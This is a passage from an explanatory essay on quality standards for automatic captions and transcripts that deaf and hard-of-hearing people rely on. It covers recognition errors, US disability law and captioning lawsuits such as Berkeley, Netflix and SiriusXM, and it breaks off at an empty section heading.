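# Quality duties for automatic captions and other auxiliary AI features that disabled people depend on

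## Automatic captions as an auxiliary AI feature, and who depends on them

Automatic captions are text that software makes from speech and shows on screen while people are talking. Video-call services, phones and video sites offer them, usually as a setting users can turn on or off, and broadcasters now use the same technology for television. The captions help hearing people catch a mumbled line or watch with the sound off, but some deaf and hard-of-hearing people have no other way to know what someone said.

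Suppose a doctor on a video call tells a patient not to take a new tablet with ibuprofen, and the caption drops the word "not". This is a realistic error, and *Captions/Subtitles*, guidance from the web standards consortium W3C, uses it as an example of a caption that contradicts the audio. A patient who hears well follows the doctor's voice and may never notice the mistake. A deaf patient who does not sign, and who cannot lip-read a small and jerky picture, has only the caption, which gives her the opposite advice. She also has fewer alternatives if the video call fails. A hearing patient can continue by telephone, but primary care providers in *Adapting telehealth to address health equity* found that failed video visits with deaf patients did not convert easily to audio.

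The captions in this appointment are an auxiliary AI feature, meaning an AI output that accompanies a product's main function (here, the video call) and that the maker treats as secondary. The deaf patient is a dependent user, meaning that the feature is her only practical way to get the information, while the hearing patient is a convenience user. AI meeting transcripts and AI image descriptions also have both kinds of user. Sighted people rarely need image descriptions, but some blind people cannot do without them.

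Dependence on captions varies with the situation as well as the person. In *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026) staged face-to-face mock appointments with ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults. Medical students in surgical masks played the doctor, and two tablets on the table showed captions from Google's speech recogniser. Eight of the ten participants lip-read at least some of the time, which the masks made impossible. "With the mask on, I definitely depended on it more," one said of the captions. Participants trusted the captions' accuracy in 26 of 29 appointments, although the software tended to get medical terms wrong.

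### How software makes a caption

A caption is the product of several pieces of software working in sequence, and each of them has its own way of failing.

A microphone records the speaker along with everything else in the room, and a detector then picks out the stretches that contain speech. If the detector classes a quiet sentence as background noise, the later stages never receive it. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem was handled at Warner Bros. Discovery, which has used the system to caption recorded television since August 2026. The system reruns the detector on the audio it rejected, at four increasingly permissive settings. The complete system left out 19 words in every thousand, compared with 29 for WhisperX, a widely used alternative.

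Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the sound into words. Its errors are often plausible wrong words, as with the medical terms in the mock appointments. It can also hallucinate, producing fluent text that matches nothing in the audio. Whisper, the speech recognition model in CAST, is prone to this when it receives silence or music. A more permissive detector catches more quiet speech but also passes more near-silence to the recogniser, which may invent words for it. Mishra and colleagues had to add further checks to keep near-silent stretches out.

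Punctuation can change the meaning of a caption, as in "No more than two tablets" and "No. More than two tablets". In a live call, the right place for a full stop often depends on words the speaker has not yet said. Captioning software can wait for those words before it punctuates, but each one delays the caption. *Efficient Punctuation Restoration via Weighted Lookahead Scoring Method for Streaming ASR Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which waiting for one more word was sometimes not enough, while waiting for four recovered most of the accuracy that software achieves with the whole sentence.

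Software produces speaker labels by grouping stretches of speech by voice. The labels are usually anonymous ("Speaker 1"), so a patient on a call with a doctor, a nurse and a relative may not know which of them proposed doubling the dose. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VocalEyes*, measured the effect of identifying speakers by showing captions in augmented-reality headsets during scripted meetings. With plain captions, participants correctly tracked who was speaking 47.2% of the time. When the display added names, a marker on the speaker's face and a profile card, the figure rose to 87.3%. All 20 participants reported typical hearing, so the result is only indirect evidence about deaf readers.

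Even a correct caption can arrive too late. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed deaf and hard-of-hearing television viewers and used a delay of about two seconds to represent live automatic captions. Captions on live US television typically lag by 7 to 12 seconds, and the survey showed that delays of that length significantly affect the viewing experience. On a medical call, even a short lag can leave a patient answering the previous question, or reading about one tablet while the doctor holds up another.

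Finally, the text has to fit on a screen. A live recogniser keeps revising its output as more sound comes in, which makes the words on screen flicker. *MeetDot* (2021), a videoconferencing system with translated captions, had room for about three lines of 60 characters over the speaker's picture and showed only the most recent part of any longer text. Making the captions steadier also made them update more slowly. The typical failure at this stage is a line that changes or disappears before anyone has finished reading it.

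This sequence does not capture meaningful sounds other than speech, such as an alarm or laughter, unless the maker adds something to detect them. WebAIM's *Captioned Doesn't Always Mean Accessible*, an October 2026 article from an accessibility centre at Utah State University, treats this as the remaining gap. It reports that many automatic tools now get the spoken words right, but that readers also need to know who is speaking and what else they would be hearing.

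### Automatic captions, edited captions, CART and transcripts

Nobody checks purely automatic captions before the reader sees them. Edited automatic captions start from the same output, but a person corrects it. Stanford University's *Captions* standard, for instance, requires human review before a video goes online. This editing is slow. Mishra and colleagues gave 15 professional captioners transcripts of 35 television programmes, without telling them which system had produced each one. The captioners needed 222 minutes per hour of programme with CAST and 254 with WhisperX. The amount of skilled work needed, even when starting from one of the better automatic systems, helps explain why so many organisations prefer to publish the raw output. Editing can also happen live. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes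 a prototype in which a group of non-professionals correct automatic captions during an event.

Communication Access Realtime Translation (CART) is live captioning by a trained person, either in the room or at a distance. The US Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements* compares it to court reporting. Some captioners type on a stenographic keyboard, while others "re-speak", repeating what they hear into automatic speech recognition (ASR) software set up for the purpose. Human live captioning can therefore use ASR, but it differs from automatic captioning because a trained person controls the text as it appears. According to Thompson and colleagues, ASR has increasingly displaced both human methods on live television over the past decade, and many viewers have complained about the quality.

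A transcript contains the same text as captions but is not synchronized with the speech. It is useful as a record but a poor substitute for captions during an appointment, because the patient reads it too late to ask questions. Stanford University does not accept a transcript alone in place of video captions. In W3C's usage, subtitles translate speech into another language for people who can hear it, although in some countries the word also covers captions.

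None of these labels guarantees quality. WebAIM still recommends that a trained captioner create or review captions, but it has come across vendors whose "professional" captions were worse than automatic ones.

### Who depends on captions

WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2025) estimates that 430 million people, over 5% of the world's population, have disabling hearing loss, defined as a loss greater than 35 decibels in the better ear. It projects that the number will exceed 700 million by 2050. More than a quarter of people over 60 have disabling hearing loss. Janabi (2026), in *Message from WHO Regional Director for Africa, Dr Mohamed Janabi*, reports that more than 1.5 billion people have some degree of hearing loss.

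These figures do not count how many people depend on captions. WHO uses "hard of hearing" for people with mild to severe hearing loss, who usually communicate in speech and may manage with hearing aids, and "deaf" mostly for people with profound loss, some of whom sign. Patients who sign need an interpreter more than captions. The people most likely to depend on captions are those who use spoken language but cannot hear enough of it. Hughes and colleagues note that interpreters are an established part of clinical routine, while patients with hearing loss who rely on spoken English are less likely to get any accommodation. Automatic captions may be the only accommodation these patients are offered.

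Hearing people probably make up most of the users of captions on any mass-market product, because there are so many more of them. They can tolerate errors because they also hear the speech, which often corrects the text before they notice a mistake, and a garbled line irritates them only for a moment. A deaf reader has to work out the correct wording from context, and she may not notice the error at all, since a missing "not", for example, leaves a grammatical sentence. WebAIM makes the same distinction between users whom poor captions inconvenience and users whom they exclude.

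This difference may also explain why auxiliary features get little testing. Few people choose a video-call product for its captions, so better captions do little for sales. Most of the staff who build and approve captions can hear the audio, so they experience them as convenience users do. Average satisfaction scores also hide the problems of dependent users. In a hypothetical product, 950 hearing users rate the captions 4.5 out of 5 and 50 dependent users rate them 2, for an average of about 4.4. If the captions become useless to the dependent users and their rating falls to 1, the average drops by only 0.05, which someone reviewing a dashboard could easily miss.

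The published research is consistent with this hypothesis but does not prove it. Hughes and colleagues describe the accuracy of captions in clinical conversation as understudied. Thompson and colleagues found only one earlier study that compared caption metrics directly with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers' ratings of television captions, although regulators in Britain and Canada have already adopted one such metric. CAST was tested carefully, but captions were the product in that case, and the tests measured errors and editing time, not whether deaf viewers understood the programme. Some companies that ship captions as an extra may test them thoroughly without publishing the results.

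### What the law asks, in outline

Effective communication, a term that recurs in disputes over caption quality, is the duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) to communicate with disabled people as effectively as with everyone else. It applies to state and local governments and to businesses and nonprofits that serve the public, including doctors' offices. Whether communication is effective depends on the length, complexity and context of the exchange and on how the person normally communicates. A written note may be enough for a question in a shop, but the Department of Justice says that a patient who signs will generally need an interpreter to discuss a serious diagnosis. State and local governments must also give "primary consideration" to the aid that the disabled person asks for, while the department only encourages private businesses to consult the person.

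Undue burden is the main limit on that duty. It means significant difficulty or expense relative to the body's resources, so a hospital chain will find it harder to claim than a village clinic will. Even if providing one aid would be an undue burden, the body must still provide another effective one if it can.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's technical standard, sort requirements into levels A, AA and AAA. Captions are required at level A for recorded video and at level AA for live content. Neither requirement sets a percentage for accuracy, but W3C advises that automatic captions are not sufficient unless someone has confirmed that they are fully accurate. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability; Accessibility of Web Information and Services* (2024) made WCAG 2.1 level AA binding on the websites and apps of state and local governments,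 including content that contractors supply, subject to an undue-burden exception. In April 2026 the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline to April 2027 for larger governments and April 2028 for smaller ones. HHS (2026), the US health department, announced in May that hospitals and clinics with federal health funding would also get an extra year, until May 2027 or, if they have fewer than 15 employees, May 2028. The older duty of effective communication applies more directly to a private appointment than WCAG does.

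There are four competing positions on how good automatic captions must be to satisfy a provider's duty. Advocates of flexible duties hold that imperfect captions are better than none, and that strict requirements would lead organisations to offer fewer of them. Advocates of equal access hold that deaf people are entitled to the same information as hearing people, and that captions too poor to convey it do not count as access. Supporters of defined quality standards want regulators to specify how accurate, timely and complete captions must be, so that providers can be held to something more exact than "effective". Supporters of a right to a human captioner think people who depend on captions should be able to insist on a trained person in settings such as medicine, courts and education, however well the software performs on average.

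## The case for flexible duties: imperfect captions are better than none

People who favour flexible duties start by pointing out that much speech is unlikely ever to be captioned by hand. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Findings and Conclusions Based on its Investigation* (2016) reports that the University of California, Berkeley had about 9,600 hours of course video on its public YouTube channel in December 2015. At the rate Mishra and colleagues measured for television, 222 minutes of work per hour of video, correcting automatic captions for these lectures would take about 35,500 hours, or roughly 18 people working full-time for a year. A lecture with one speaker may be quicker to correct than a television programme, but correcting the whole library would still be a large job, while software can caption it at little cost.

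This argument works even if automatic captions are fairly bad. Suppose a city streams 500 hours of meetings a year and can afford human captioners for 100 of them. If a deaf resident gets a quarter as much from an hour with automatic captions as from an hour with human ones, then automatic captions on all 500 hours give her the equivalent of 125 human-captioned hours, compared with 100 if the city uses only human captioners. If the city uses human captioners for the 100 most important hours and software for the other 400, she gets the equivalent of 200.

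A bad caption is sometimes worse than no caption, which the calculation doesn't account for. A patient with no captions knows that she has missed what the doctor said and can ask for it in writing. But if she reads in an incorrect caption that she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, she has no reason to ask. The argument that imperfect captions are better than none is therefore most convincing for things like recorded lectures, where an error usually does little harm, and least convincing for medical appointments and court hearings.

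### The 2024 web rule on captions

The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024), the web rule for state and local governments, defends flexibility in detail. While drafting the rule, the department asked the public about the timing and cost of captions for live events such as council meetings and online classes. No commenter wanted to exempt live events from captioning altogether, but they disagreed about whether captions made by software alone would be enough.

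Commenters who favoured automatic captions pointed out that these are widely available and cost a public body nothing beyond its Zoom licence. They expected the software to keep improving, perhaps until it surpassed professional captioners. Human captioners cost much more and are in short supply, so public bodies have to book them well ahead. These commenters argued that governments would put fewer meetings, hearings and courses online if the rule required a human captioner every time. Some of the people who lost access would themselves be disabled, such as wheelchair users who struggle to get to the town hall.

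Other commenters replied that automatic captions may not be sufficient in a virtual classroom or courtroom. There, a mistake in a word, a speaker's name or a punctuation mark can change the meaning, and a deaf participant has to respond in real time.

Several commenters proposed tiers as a compromise:

- Governments would use human captioners by default and automatic captions only as a last resort.
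- Governments would use automatic captions by default and provide a human captioner when a disabled person asked for one.
- Governments would use human captioners for events with a wide audience, such as graduations, and automatic captions for private meetings and courses unless someone asked for a human.

The choice of default determines who has to plan ahead. If a county uses automatic captions unless someone requests a captioner, a deaf resident who wants to follow a board meeting has to find out about it and make the request early enough for the county to book a captioner. A hearing resident can decide five minutes beforehand to watch. If the county books a captioner for every meeting, the deaf resident has the same freedom, but the county also pays for captioners at meetings where nobody needs them.

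The Department of Justice adopted none of these schemes. It also declined to set a numerical accuracy standard or to tell governments which captioning method to use. It gave three reasons: professional live captioning is costly and scarce, requiring it for every event could discourage governments from holding events online, and captioning technology is changing so fast that detailed specifications could soon be out of date. Governments may choose whatever method best meets the WCAG requirement with current technology. The department applied the same reasoning to recorded video.

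But it conceded that automatic captions are "currently not sufficiently accurate in many contexts", including technical or complex discussions. It also cited W3C's advice that they generally need editing. A government may therefore use automatic captions under the rule, but it takes the risk that they won't be good enough.

The worry about outdated specifications has some basis. In its *Complaint Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022) against Berkeley, the Department of Justice objected that the automatic captions on the university's YouTube channels had no punctuation and that automatic captioning "cannot and does not identify the speaker". Software now does both, if imperfectly. If regulators had banned automatic captions in 2022 on these grounds, the ban would already look outdated. A requirement about the result would stay relevant longer, because deaf viewers will need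 to know who is speaking whatever technology produces the text. Regulators can also raise a numerical threshold as software improves. Rapid progress is therefore a stronger argument against prescribing a method than against prescribing a level of quality, though broadcasters have other objections to caption metrics.

The lack of an accuracy test also disadvantages people who rely on captions. A town can switch on automatic captions, see text on the screen and conclude that it has complied. A deaf resident who finds the text unusable then has to complain and persuade someone that it is bad enough to break the rule, with no agreed minimum accuracy to cite.

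The rule does offer her some protection. A government that falls short of WCAG can still comply if it shows that the shortfall has a minimal effect on access, meaning that disabled people can still get the same information as everyone else, with substantially equivalent timeliness, privacy, independence and ease of use. A misspelt street name in the captions of a planning meeting would probably pass this test, while a missing "not" in an evacuation order should fail it. The test is sensible, but it requires judging each case, and a town that never checks its captions may not do that until someone complains.

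The department's main answer to concerns about cost was the undue burden defence, along with a similar exception for changes that would fundamentally alter a service. For example, a village that could not afford a captioner for every committee meeting might hire one for the annual budget hearing and use software for the rest.

Some commenters feared that governments would delete recordings of old hearings to avoid captioning them. The Department of Justice suggested that governments first check whether one of the rule's exceptions applied, such as the one for archived web content. Under that exception, a town may be able to leave an old recording uncaptioned until a disabled person asks for access. The older duty of effective communication then applies.

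### The 2026 extension

On 20 April 2026, four days before larger governments had to start complying, the Department of Justice postponed the rule by a year. Governments serving 50,000 or more people now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller governments and special districts have until 26 April 2028.

The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. Generative AI could not yet reliably fix inaccessible content at scale, so people had to do more of the work. University and school associations had asked for more time, and one warned that rushing to comply could turn into box-ticking. The department was also concerned about lawsuits, since disabled people can sue governments under the ADA to make them comply and can recover their legal fees. It added that some of the W3C guidance linked from the standard can change without notice, which could leave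 governments unsure what they had to do.

These reasons concern websites and apps in general, so they are little help in judging whether automatic captions have become good enough. In 2024 the department cited the rapid development of captioning technology as a reason not to specify quality, and in 2026 it cited the slow development of accessibility technology as a reason to delay. Both times it asked less of governments, but the two reasons are compatible, because software that transcribes speech can improve faster than software that repairs a badly structured document.

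The department also changed its view of the undue burden defence. In 2024 it had offered the defence as reassurance to governments worried about costs, and disability advocates later argued that it made a delay unnecessary. The department replied in 2026 that using the defence is expensive. The head of the public body, or someone the head designates, has to consider all the resources available for the service and put the reasons in writing, and the body may still have to defend its conclusion in court. This is a fair point in favour of flexible duties, because a small town may find it easier to take a video down than to document why it cannot afford to caption it.

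The department estimated that the delay would save governments $2.775 billion on all web and app work over ten years, at present value. About $1.04 billion comes from paying the start-up costs a year later. The remaining $1.74 billion or so is a year of running costs that drops out of the ten-year period, along with the year of accessibility those costs would have paid for. The department could not quantify what disabled people would lose from the delay, so the estimate covers only the savings.

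The National Federation of the Blind (2026) sued the Justice Department in a Maryland federal court on 21 May, along with HHS, which had made a similar extension. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), writing for the law firm Seyfarth, the federation argues that the agencies had no good cause to skip public comment before changing the dates. It also argues that the Justice Department did not seriously consider how the delay would affect disabled people, and it wants the court to restore the original deadlines. Its examples include people who could not complete an unemployment application or use telehealth because a website was inaccessible.

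In *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026), the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses and other small entities, supported the extension of the deadlines and urged the Department of Justice to withdraw the 2024 rule altogether. The department had already announced in its September 2025 regulatory agenda that it planned to reconsider whether parts of the rule could be made cheaper, without giving a date. When it postponed the deadlines, it said it might propose substantive changes during the extra year and otherwise expected to apply the rule on the new dates, barring further delays.

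The federation's lawsuit was still pending on 10 November 2026, according to Accessibility.com's *Title II Accessibility*, and the federation had asked for judgment without a trial. No ruling or new proposal appears to have followed by early December. *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) advises governments to treat the extension as a tight timeline. Governments still owe disabled people effective communication under the older ADA rules, whatever happens to the deadlines.

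### What happened at Berkeley

Berkeley is a well-known example of a provider that withdrew content after regulators asked for better captions. The National Association of the Deaf first asked the university to make its free online lectures accessible, then complained to the Justice Department in April 2014. Stacy Nowak, a member of the association and a deaf professor at Gallaudet University, wanted to use a Berkeley journalism course in her teaching.

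In its 2016 findings, the Department of Justice reported that only 75 of the 543 Berkeley YouTube videos it could identify had manual captions. Many of the others had YouTube's automatic captions, which the department described as "inaccurate and incomplete". It did not publish an error rate or say how accurate the captions would have to be. It also found problems unrelated to captions, such as slides that people with low vision could not read and documents that did not work with screen readers. It concluded that Berkeley had violated the ADA and told the university to bring its content up to WCAG 2.0 level AA and to compensate the people harmed.

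Berkeley responded in March 2017 by ending public access to its old lectures, suspending them on iTunes U and putting the YouTube recordings behind a campus login. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures* (2017) put the collection at more than 20,000 video and audio files. According to a news report reposted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *More MOOC problems* (2017), the university said that captions would cost at least $1 million and that viewers watched the older videos for less than eight minutes on average. Berkeley preferred to spend the money on new, accessible material. If the estimate covered the 9,600 hours of course video on YouTube, captioning would cost about $104 an hour, or $1.74 a minute.

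Berkeley could use the undue burden defence, but the department found that the university had not shown that it applied. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, complains in *Justice Department Disability Demands Raise Serious Free Speech Issues* that the department paid "only lip service" to the defence. The findings do deal with Berkeley's burden in a single sentence, without discussing any figures. But Berkeley had to prove the burden, and a cost of $1 million does not settle the matter without evidence of the university's available resources.

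It is also unclear how much of the withdrawal was due to the demand for captions, though that demand made the old lectures more expensive to keep public. In May 2015, more than a year before the findings, Berkeley had told the department that it would limit new recordings on YouTube and iTunes U to enrolled students for "budget reasons". The investigation was already under way and may have influenced that decision. In 2017 the university also said it wanted to protect instructors' work from "pirates" who reused it for profit, as quoted in Seyfarth's *UC Berkeley To Remove More Than 20,000 Online Videos From Public Access* (2017).

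The withdrawal harmed members of the public who had been able to use the lectures, and deaf people gained nothing from it. The American Council of the Blind criticised Berkeley for building "a wall" around the lectures instead of looking for a way to make them accessible. Other people soon put copies online. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley Deleting Online Content to Comply with Accessibility Orders* reports that the site LBRY had mirrored the collection. The copies preserved the lectures for hearing viewers, but deaf viewers could no longer expect Berkeley to caption them.

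Berkeley kept publishing video, however. In its 2022 complaint, the Department of Justice counted more than 25,000 public videos on at least 93 Berkeley YouTube channels. More than 20,000 of them had no captions or only automatic ones. The department alleged that the university could have corrected the automatic captions but did not. By then, Berkeley had known about the department's objections for over five years and was still posting videos without edited captions.

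The two sides settled, and a federal court approved the agreement in December 2022. The Department of Justice's *Consent Decree Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022) let the university set priorities. Berkeley had nine months to make new recordings accessible and three years for older ones. On YouTube and similar platforms, it had to fix an older recording only if it was less than two years old or had at least 750 views. Members of the public could request access to anything else, and Berkeley had to respond within seven days and normally handle the request within four weeks. The university could still claim undue burden. When someone reported a barrier, it had to make a good-faith effort to fix the content "rather than remove the content from public access".

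These terms weaken the claim that strict duties must lead to withdrawal. A regulator can exempt old videos that hardly anyone watches, provide for access to them on request, and require providers to try to repair content before taking it down. But the Berkeley case does not show how often withdrawal happens elsewhere. If a university never publishes its lectures because it fears the cost of captioning them, the public does not notice the loss.

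The decree contains no mention of captions. It requires only WCAG 2.0 level AA and sets no limit on caption errors. The department had argued in its complaint that inaccurate automatic captions made videos inaccessible, so Berkeley had little reason to assume that unedited ones would pass. An independent auditor, whose team had to include disabled people, was to review samples of the content by hand after 9, 21 and 33 months and judge whether they complied.

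So the department was able to challenge bad captions even without an accuracy number. The court order came more than eight and a half years after the deaf association's complaint, and the deadline for older recordings was three years after that. The decree was due to expire in June 2026 unless the court extended it.

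## The case for equal access: what the captioning lawsuits have won

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD), whose complaint prompted the Berkeley investigation, judges captions by what hearing people get from the same recording. Disability Rights Advocates, a nonprofit law firm that has represented the NAD in court, uses the same standard. In their view, a deaf person who reads unchecked automatic text of a podcast does not yet have equal access, because she can't rely on getting the host's actual words as a hearing listener can.

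The legal basis for this view is that the ADA judges a service for disabled customers against what other customers get. The National Association of the Deaf's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021), which opened its case against the audio company SiriusXM, cites the law's ban on services "not as effective as what is provided to others". On this reading, a company does not meet its duty just by putting some text on the screen. The NAD did not object to software doing most of the transcription, but said that automatic transcripts then need a "minimally burdensome human cleanup" to make them accurate and label the speakers.

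Even a few errors can make a whole transcript less useful. Suppose the transcript of a health podcast has 100 lines, and three contain mistakes that change the meaning. A deaf reader doesn't know which three, so she can either believe all 100 lines and be wrong about three, or look up anything she wants to act on, which a hearing listener rarely has to do. This argument is weaker for a comedy show, where a wrong line may only spoil a joke. But the NAD asks for access to comedy too, because hearing customers get the whole library.

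W3C advises that someone must confirm automatic captions are fully accurate, which supports the advocates' case. This advice explains how to meet WCAG but is not part of the standard, so a provider does not fail WCAG merely by ignoring it.

Better software reduces the time spent on corrections, but even if it makes no mistakes, a checker still has to listen to the whole recording. Listening once to Berkeley's 9,600 hours of course video would take one person almost five years of full-time work.

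"Fully accurate" is also a stricter test than equal access. Hearing people mishear or miss words too, such as when two podcast hosts talk over each other. A transcript that lost only those words would leave a deaf reader about as well off as a hearing listener. Human captioners don't always achieve full accuracy either, as WebAIM found with some vendors' "professional" captions. Equal access seems to require only that a deaf reader can rely on the text about as much as a hearing person relies on the sound. No judge in the cases below ruled on how many errors that standard allows.

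### Netflix: does the law cover streaming at all?

When the NAD sued Netflix in a Massachusetts federal court in 2011, much of the company's streaming catalogue had no captions. The two sides disagreed about whether the ADA applied to a streaming service. The law bans discrimination in "places of public accommodation", and the examples Congress listed in 1990 include cinemas, shops and libraries.

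Netflix asked the court to rule in its favour before hearing any evidence. It argued that a website is not a place and that its customers watch in their own homes. It also argued that a 2010 law on online video already dealt with captions, and that it did not control the rights to add captions to other companies' films.

Judge Michael Ponsor rejected Netflix's request in June 2012. He reasoned that the ADA covers the services "of" a public accommodation, wherever the customer receives them. He pointed out that Netflix's reading would exempt plumbers and pizza delivery companies because they serve people at home. He also held that Netflix could comply with both the ADA and the 2010 law. His ruling allowed the case to continue but did not establish that Netflix had discriminated against anyone.

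The parties settled that October. Netflix paid $755,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees and agreed to caption all its streaming video by 2014. It also agreed that by 2016 it would caption new titles within seven days of release. These commitments covered how much video had captions and how soon they appeared, which made sense when the main problem was that many titles had none.

In 2015, the federal appeals court for the western states reached the opposite conclusion from Judge Ponsor. In a separate case about Netflix's captions, it held that the ADA did not cover the service because it had no connection to a physical place. Deaf customers in both Massachusetts and California still got captions because of the settlement.

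### Harvard and MIT: missing captions and unreliable ones

The NAD sued Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2015. Both universities published free courses and lectures online, and the NAD complained that many of the videos had no captions or had captions too inaccurate to understand.

The NAD and three individuals sued MIT on behalf of a proposed class of people in the same position (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Consent Decree*, 2020). They relied on the ADA and on section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Section 504 gave them a second legal basis if a court decided that the ADA did not cover websites.

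Harvard and MIT asked the court to dismiss the cases or pause them until the Department of Justice wrote rules for websites. The court refused in 2016. A pause could have lasted a long time, since the department abandoned its planned rules in 2017 and its 2024 web rule does not cover private universities.

In March 2019 the court also let most of the claims against Harvard go ahead. But it held that the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content protected Harvard from part of the claim about third-party videos. This limit matters for auxiliary AI features because a site often shows a video that someone else made, with captions from a third company's software. The ruling did not address how accurate Harvard's own captions had to be.

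Harvard settled in November 2019, agreeing to caption new public videos, to caption older ones within five business days of a request, and to provide live captions for university-wide events that it streamed. MIT accepted similar terms in February 2020. Harvard paid about $1.6 million in legal fees and MIT about $1.05 million. As in the later Berkeley settlement, the plaintiffs accepted that a university did not have to caption its whole back catalogue at once.

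### SiriusXM and Pandora: from no transcripts to edited ones

The NAD and five deaf professionals sued SiriusXM and two companies it had bought, Pandora and Stitcher, in December 2021. None of the three showed transcripts in its podcast service. Pandora alone offered more than 600,000 episodes.

The individual plaintiffs explained in the complaint what they were missing. Amber Martin, a psychology lecturer, wanted to assign podcasts to her students. Mei Nishimoto wanted to share educational podcasts with her kindergarten-age daughter but couldn't check beforehand whether they were suitable. Rebecca Alexander, a psychotherapist with some remaining hearing, needed to read a transcript while she listened. Her example shows that a dependent user may hear some of the information and still need the text.

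Some podcasts published transcripts on their own websites, but SiriusXM, Pandora and Stitcher did not display them. The complaint argued that deaf people had to search for each transcript while hearing customers found everything in one app. For these shows, the companies could have improved access without transcribing anything. Podnews' *SiriusXM* (2022) pointed out that several podcast hosting companies already supported a standard tag for attaching a transcript to an episode.

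According to Podnews, SiriusXM responded to the complaint in August 2022 by calling the lawsuit "unnecessary" and "a public relations campaign". It called a demand for transcripts of every show on its platform "completely unreasonable". It also said Stitcher had transcripts for some podcasts and that it had been working to choose captioning technology.

SiriusXM's objection to transcribing every show is stronger for human-edited transcripts than for automatic ones. If a company carried 1,000 hour-long weekly shows, correcting their automatic transcripts at the editing rate Mishra and colleagues measured for television would take nearly 100 full-time workers. Editing podcast transcripts may be faster, because they don't have to fit on a television screen. But the cleanup that the NAD called "minimally burdensome" would still be expensive for a whole library, even though the cost for one show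 would be modest.

The companies and the NAD spent almost five years on the case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of the Deaf v. SiriusXM Holdings Inc* shows that they jointly asked for a pause in early 2022, resumed that summer and then repeatedly extended the deadlines for gathering evidence. Alexander withdrew her individual claims in March 2023. In a letter to the court, Disability Rights Advocates (2024) set out a joint proposal to reopen the gathering of evidence for a limited time and then ask the judge to decide the case without a trial. Up to November 2023, the Clearinghouse docket records no ruling on whether the companies had broken the law, and later accounts of the settlement do not mention one.

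On 16 November 2026 the parties filed a proposed consent decree. Harrison (2026), in *SiriusXM Podcast Accessibility Case Ends With $1.5 Million Agreement*, reports that it applies to new episodes of the English-language podcasts it covers. It sets three levels of service:

- New episodes of all covered podcasts get a transcript, which software can produce.
- For shows that the companies own or license individually, the transcript must also identify speakers, describe sounds such as laughter and music, and have proper punctuation and formatting.
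- For 30 shows, a person must also review and correct the automatic transcript. The plaintiffs choose these from the 50 English-language podcasts that earn the companies the most revenue.

If each of the 30 shows released an hour a week, correcting them would take about three full-time editors at the television rate. This is a small commitment for a company that paid $3.5 billion for Pandora. The most popular shows probably reach many deaf readers, and choosing from the top 50 also lets the plaintiffs pick shows that the software handles badly, such as those with several people talking at once.

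Revenue is a poor guide to how much harm an error could do, though. A celebrity interview show may qualify for human editing while a less profitable podcast about medication doesn't, so a deaf person who wants the medication podcast will have to rely on automatic text.

The decree's measures to improve the automatic transcripts include custom dictionaries of words and phrases used in particular podcasts, according to *SiriusXM and Pandora Agree to Provide High-Quality Podcast Transcripts* (Maccarone, 2026), a press release from Disability Rights Advocates. A dictionary can help the software recognise a regular guest's surname or the name of a drug. It is unlikely to stop the software from omitting "not", because that word is already in its vocabulary.

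The companies must also evaluate the quality of their transcripts every year and look for the best available transcription vendor, with the stated aim of keeping quality "at the top of industry standards". This kind of requirement doesn't go out of date as software improves, as the Department of Justice worried detailed specifications would. But if the whole industry publishes unreliable transcripts, a company can match the best of them and still leave deaf readers without text they can trust.

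SiriusXM and Pandora will also train staff on Deaf culture and communication access, and write a style guide with feedback from the plaintiffs. The guide could settle practical matters such as how to show two people speaking at once. It also gives deaf people some influence over the format before the companies publish thousands of transcripts.

The most specific of these terms are also the easiest to check. A deaf reader can see whether a transcript names the speakers or breaks the text into paragraphs, but not whether the words are right. For most shows, checking the words depends on the companies' annual evaluation. Neither Harrison's account nor the summary in Disability Rights Advocates' *National Association of the Deaf v. SiriusXM* mentions a minimum accuracy, a way of measuring it, or a duty to publish the evaluation's results.

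The decree will run for three years from the day Judge Jeannette Vargas signs it, according to Harrison. Because it is a court order, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to enforce it if the companies don't comply. Enforcement should be straightforward if one of the 30 shows has no human editor. It would be harder if an automatic transcript were full of mistakes, unless the annual evaluation gave the judge a standard to measure them against.

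Older episodes are another gap. A deaf listener who discovers a podcast in 2027 may find transcripts for its latest season but not for earlier ones. Harvard and Berkeley had to respond to requests for older recordings, but neither summary of the SiriusXM decree mentions a similar arrangement.

The NAD argued in 2021 that automatic transcripts need human cleanup, but in 2026 it settled for cleanup of only 30 shows. One likely reason is that it might have lost at trial, since courts disagree about whether the ADA covers online businesses. Speech recognition had also improved, which made unedited transcripts more useful than they were in 2021. Emily Roznowski, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, compared the result with the situation before the lawsuit, when SiriusXM offered no transcripts. Podnews' *SiriusXM and Pandora Agree to Provide High-Quality Podcast Transcripts* (2026) quotes her as saying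 the new ones would be among "the highest quality transcripts in the industry".

In practice, this is close to a compromise that some commenters proposed for the 2024 web rule, with automatic text for most material and human work where the audience is largest. Advocates of equal access still see the automatic text as a step towards a duty that the company has not fully met, while advocates of flexible duties think it may be all that the company owes.

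### Suing over captions that already exist

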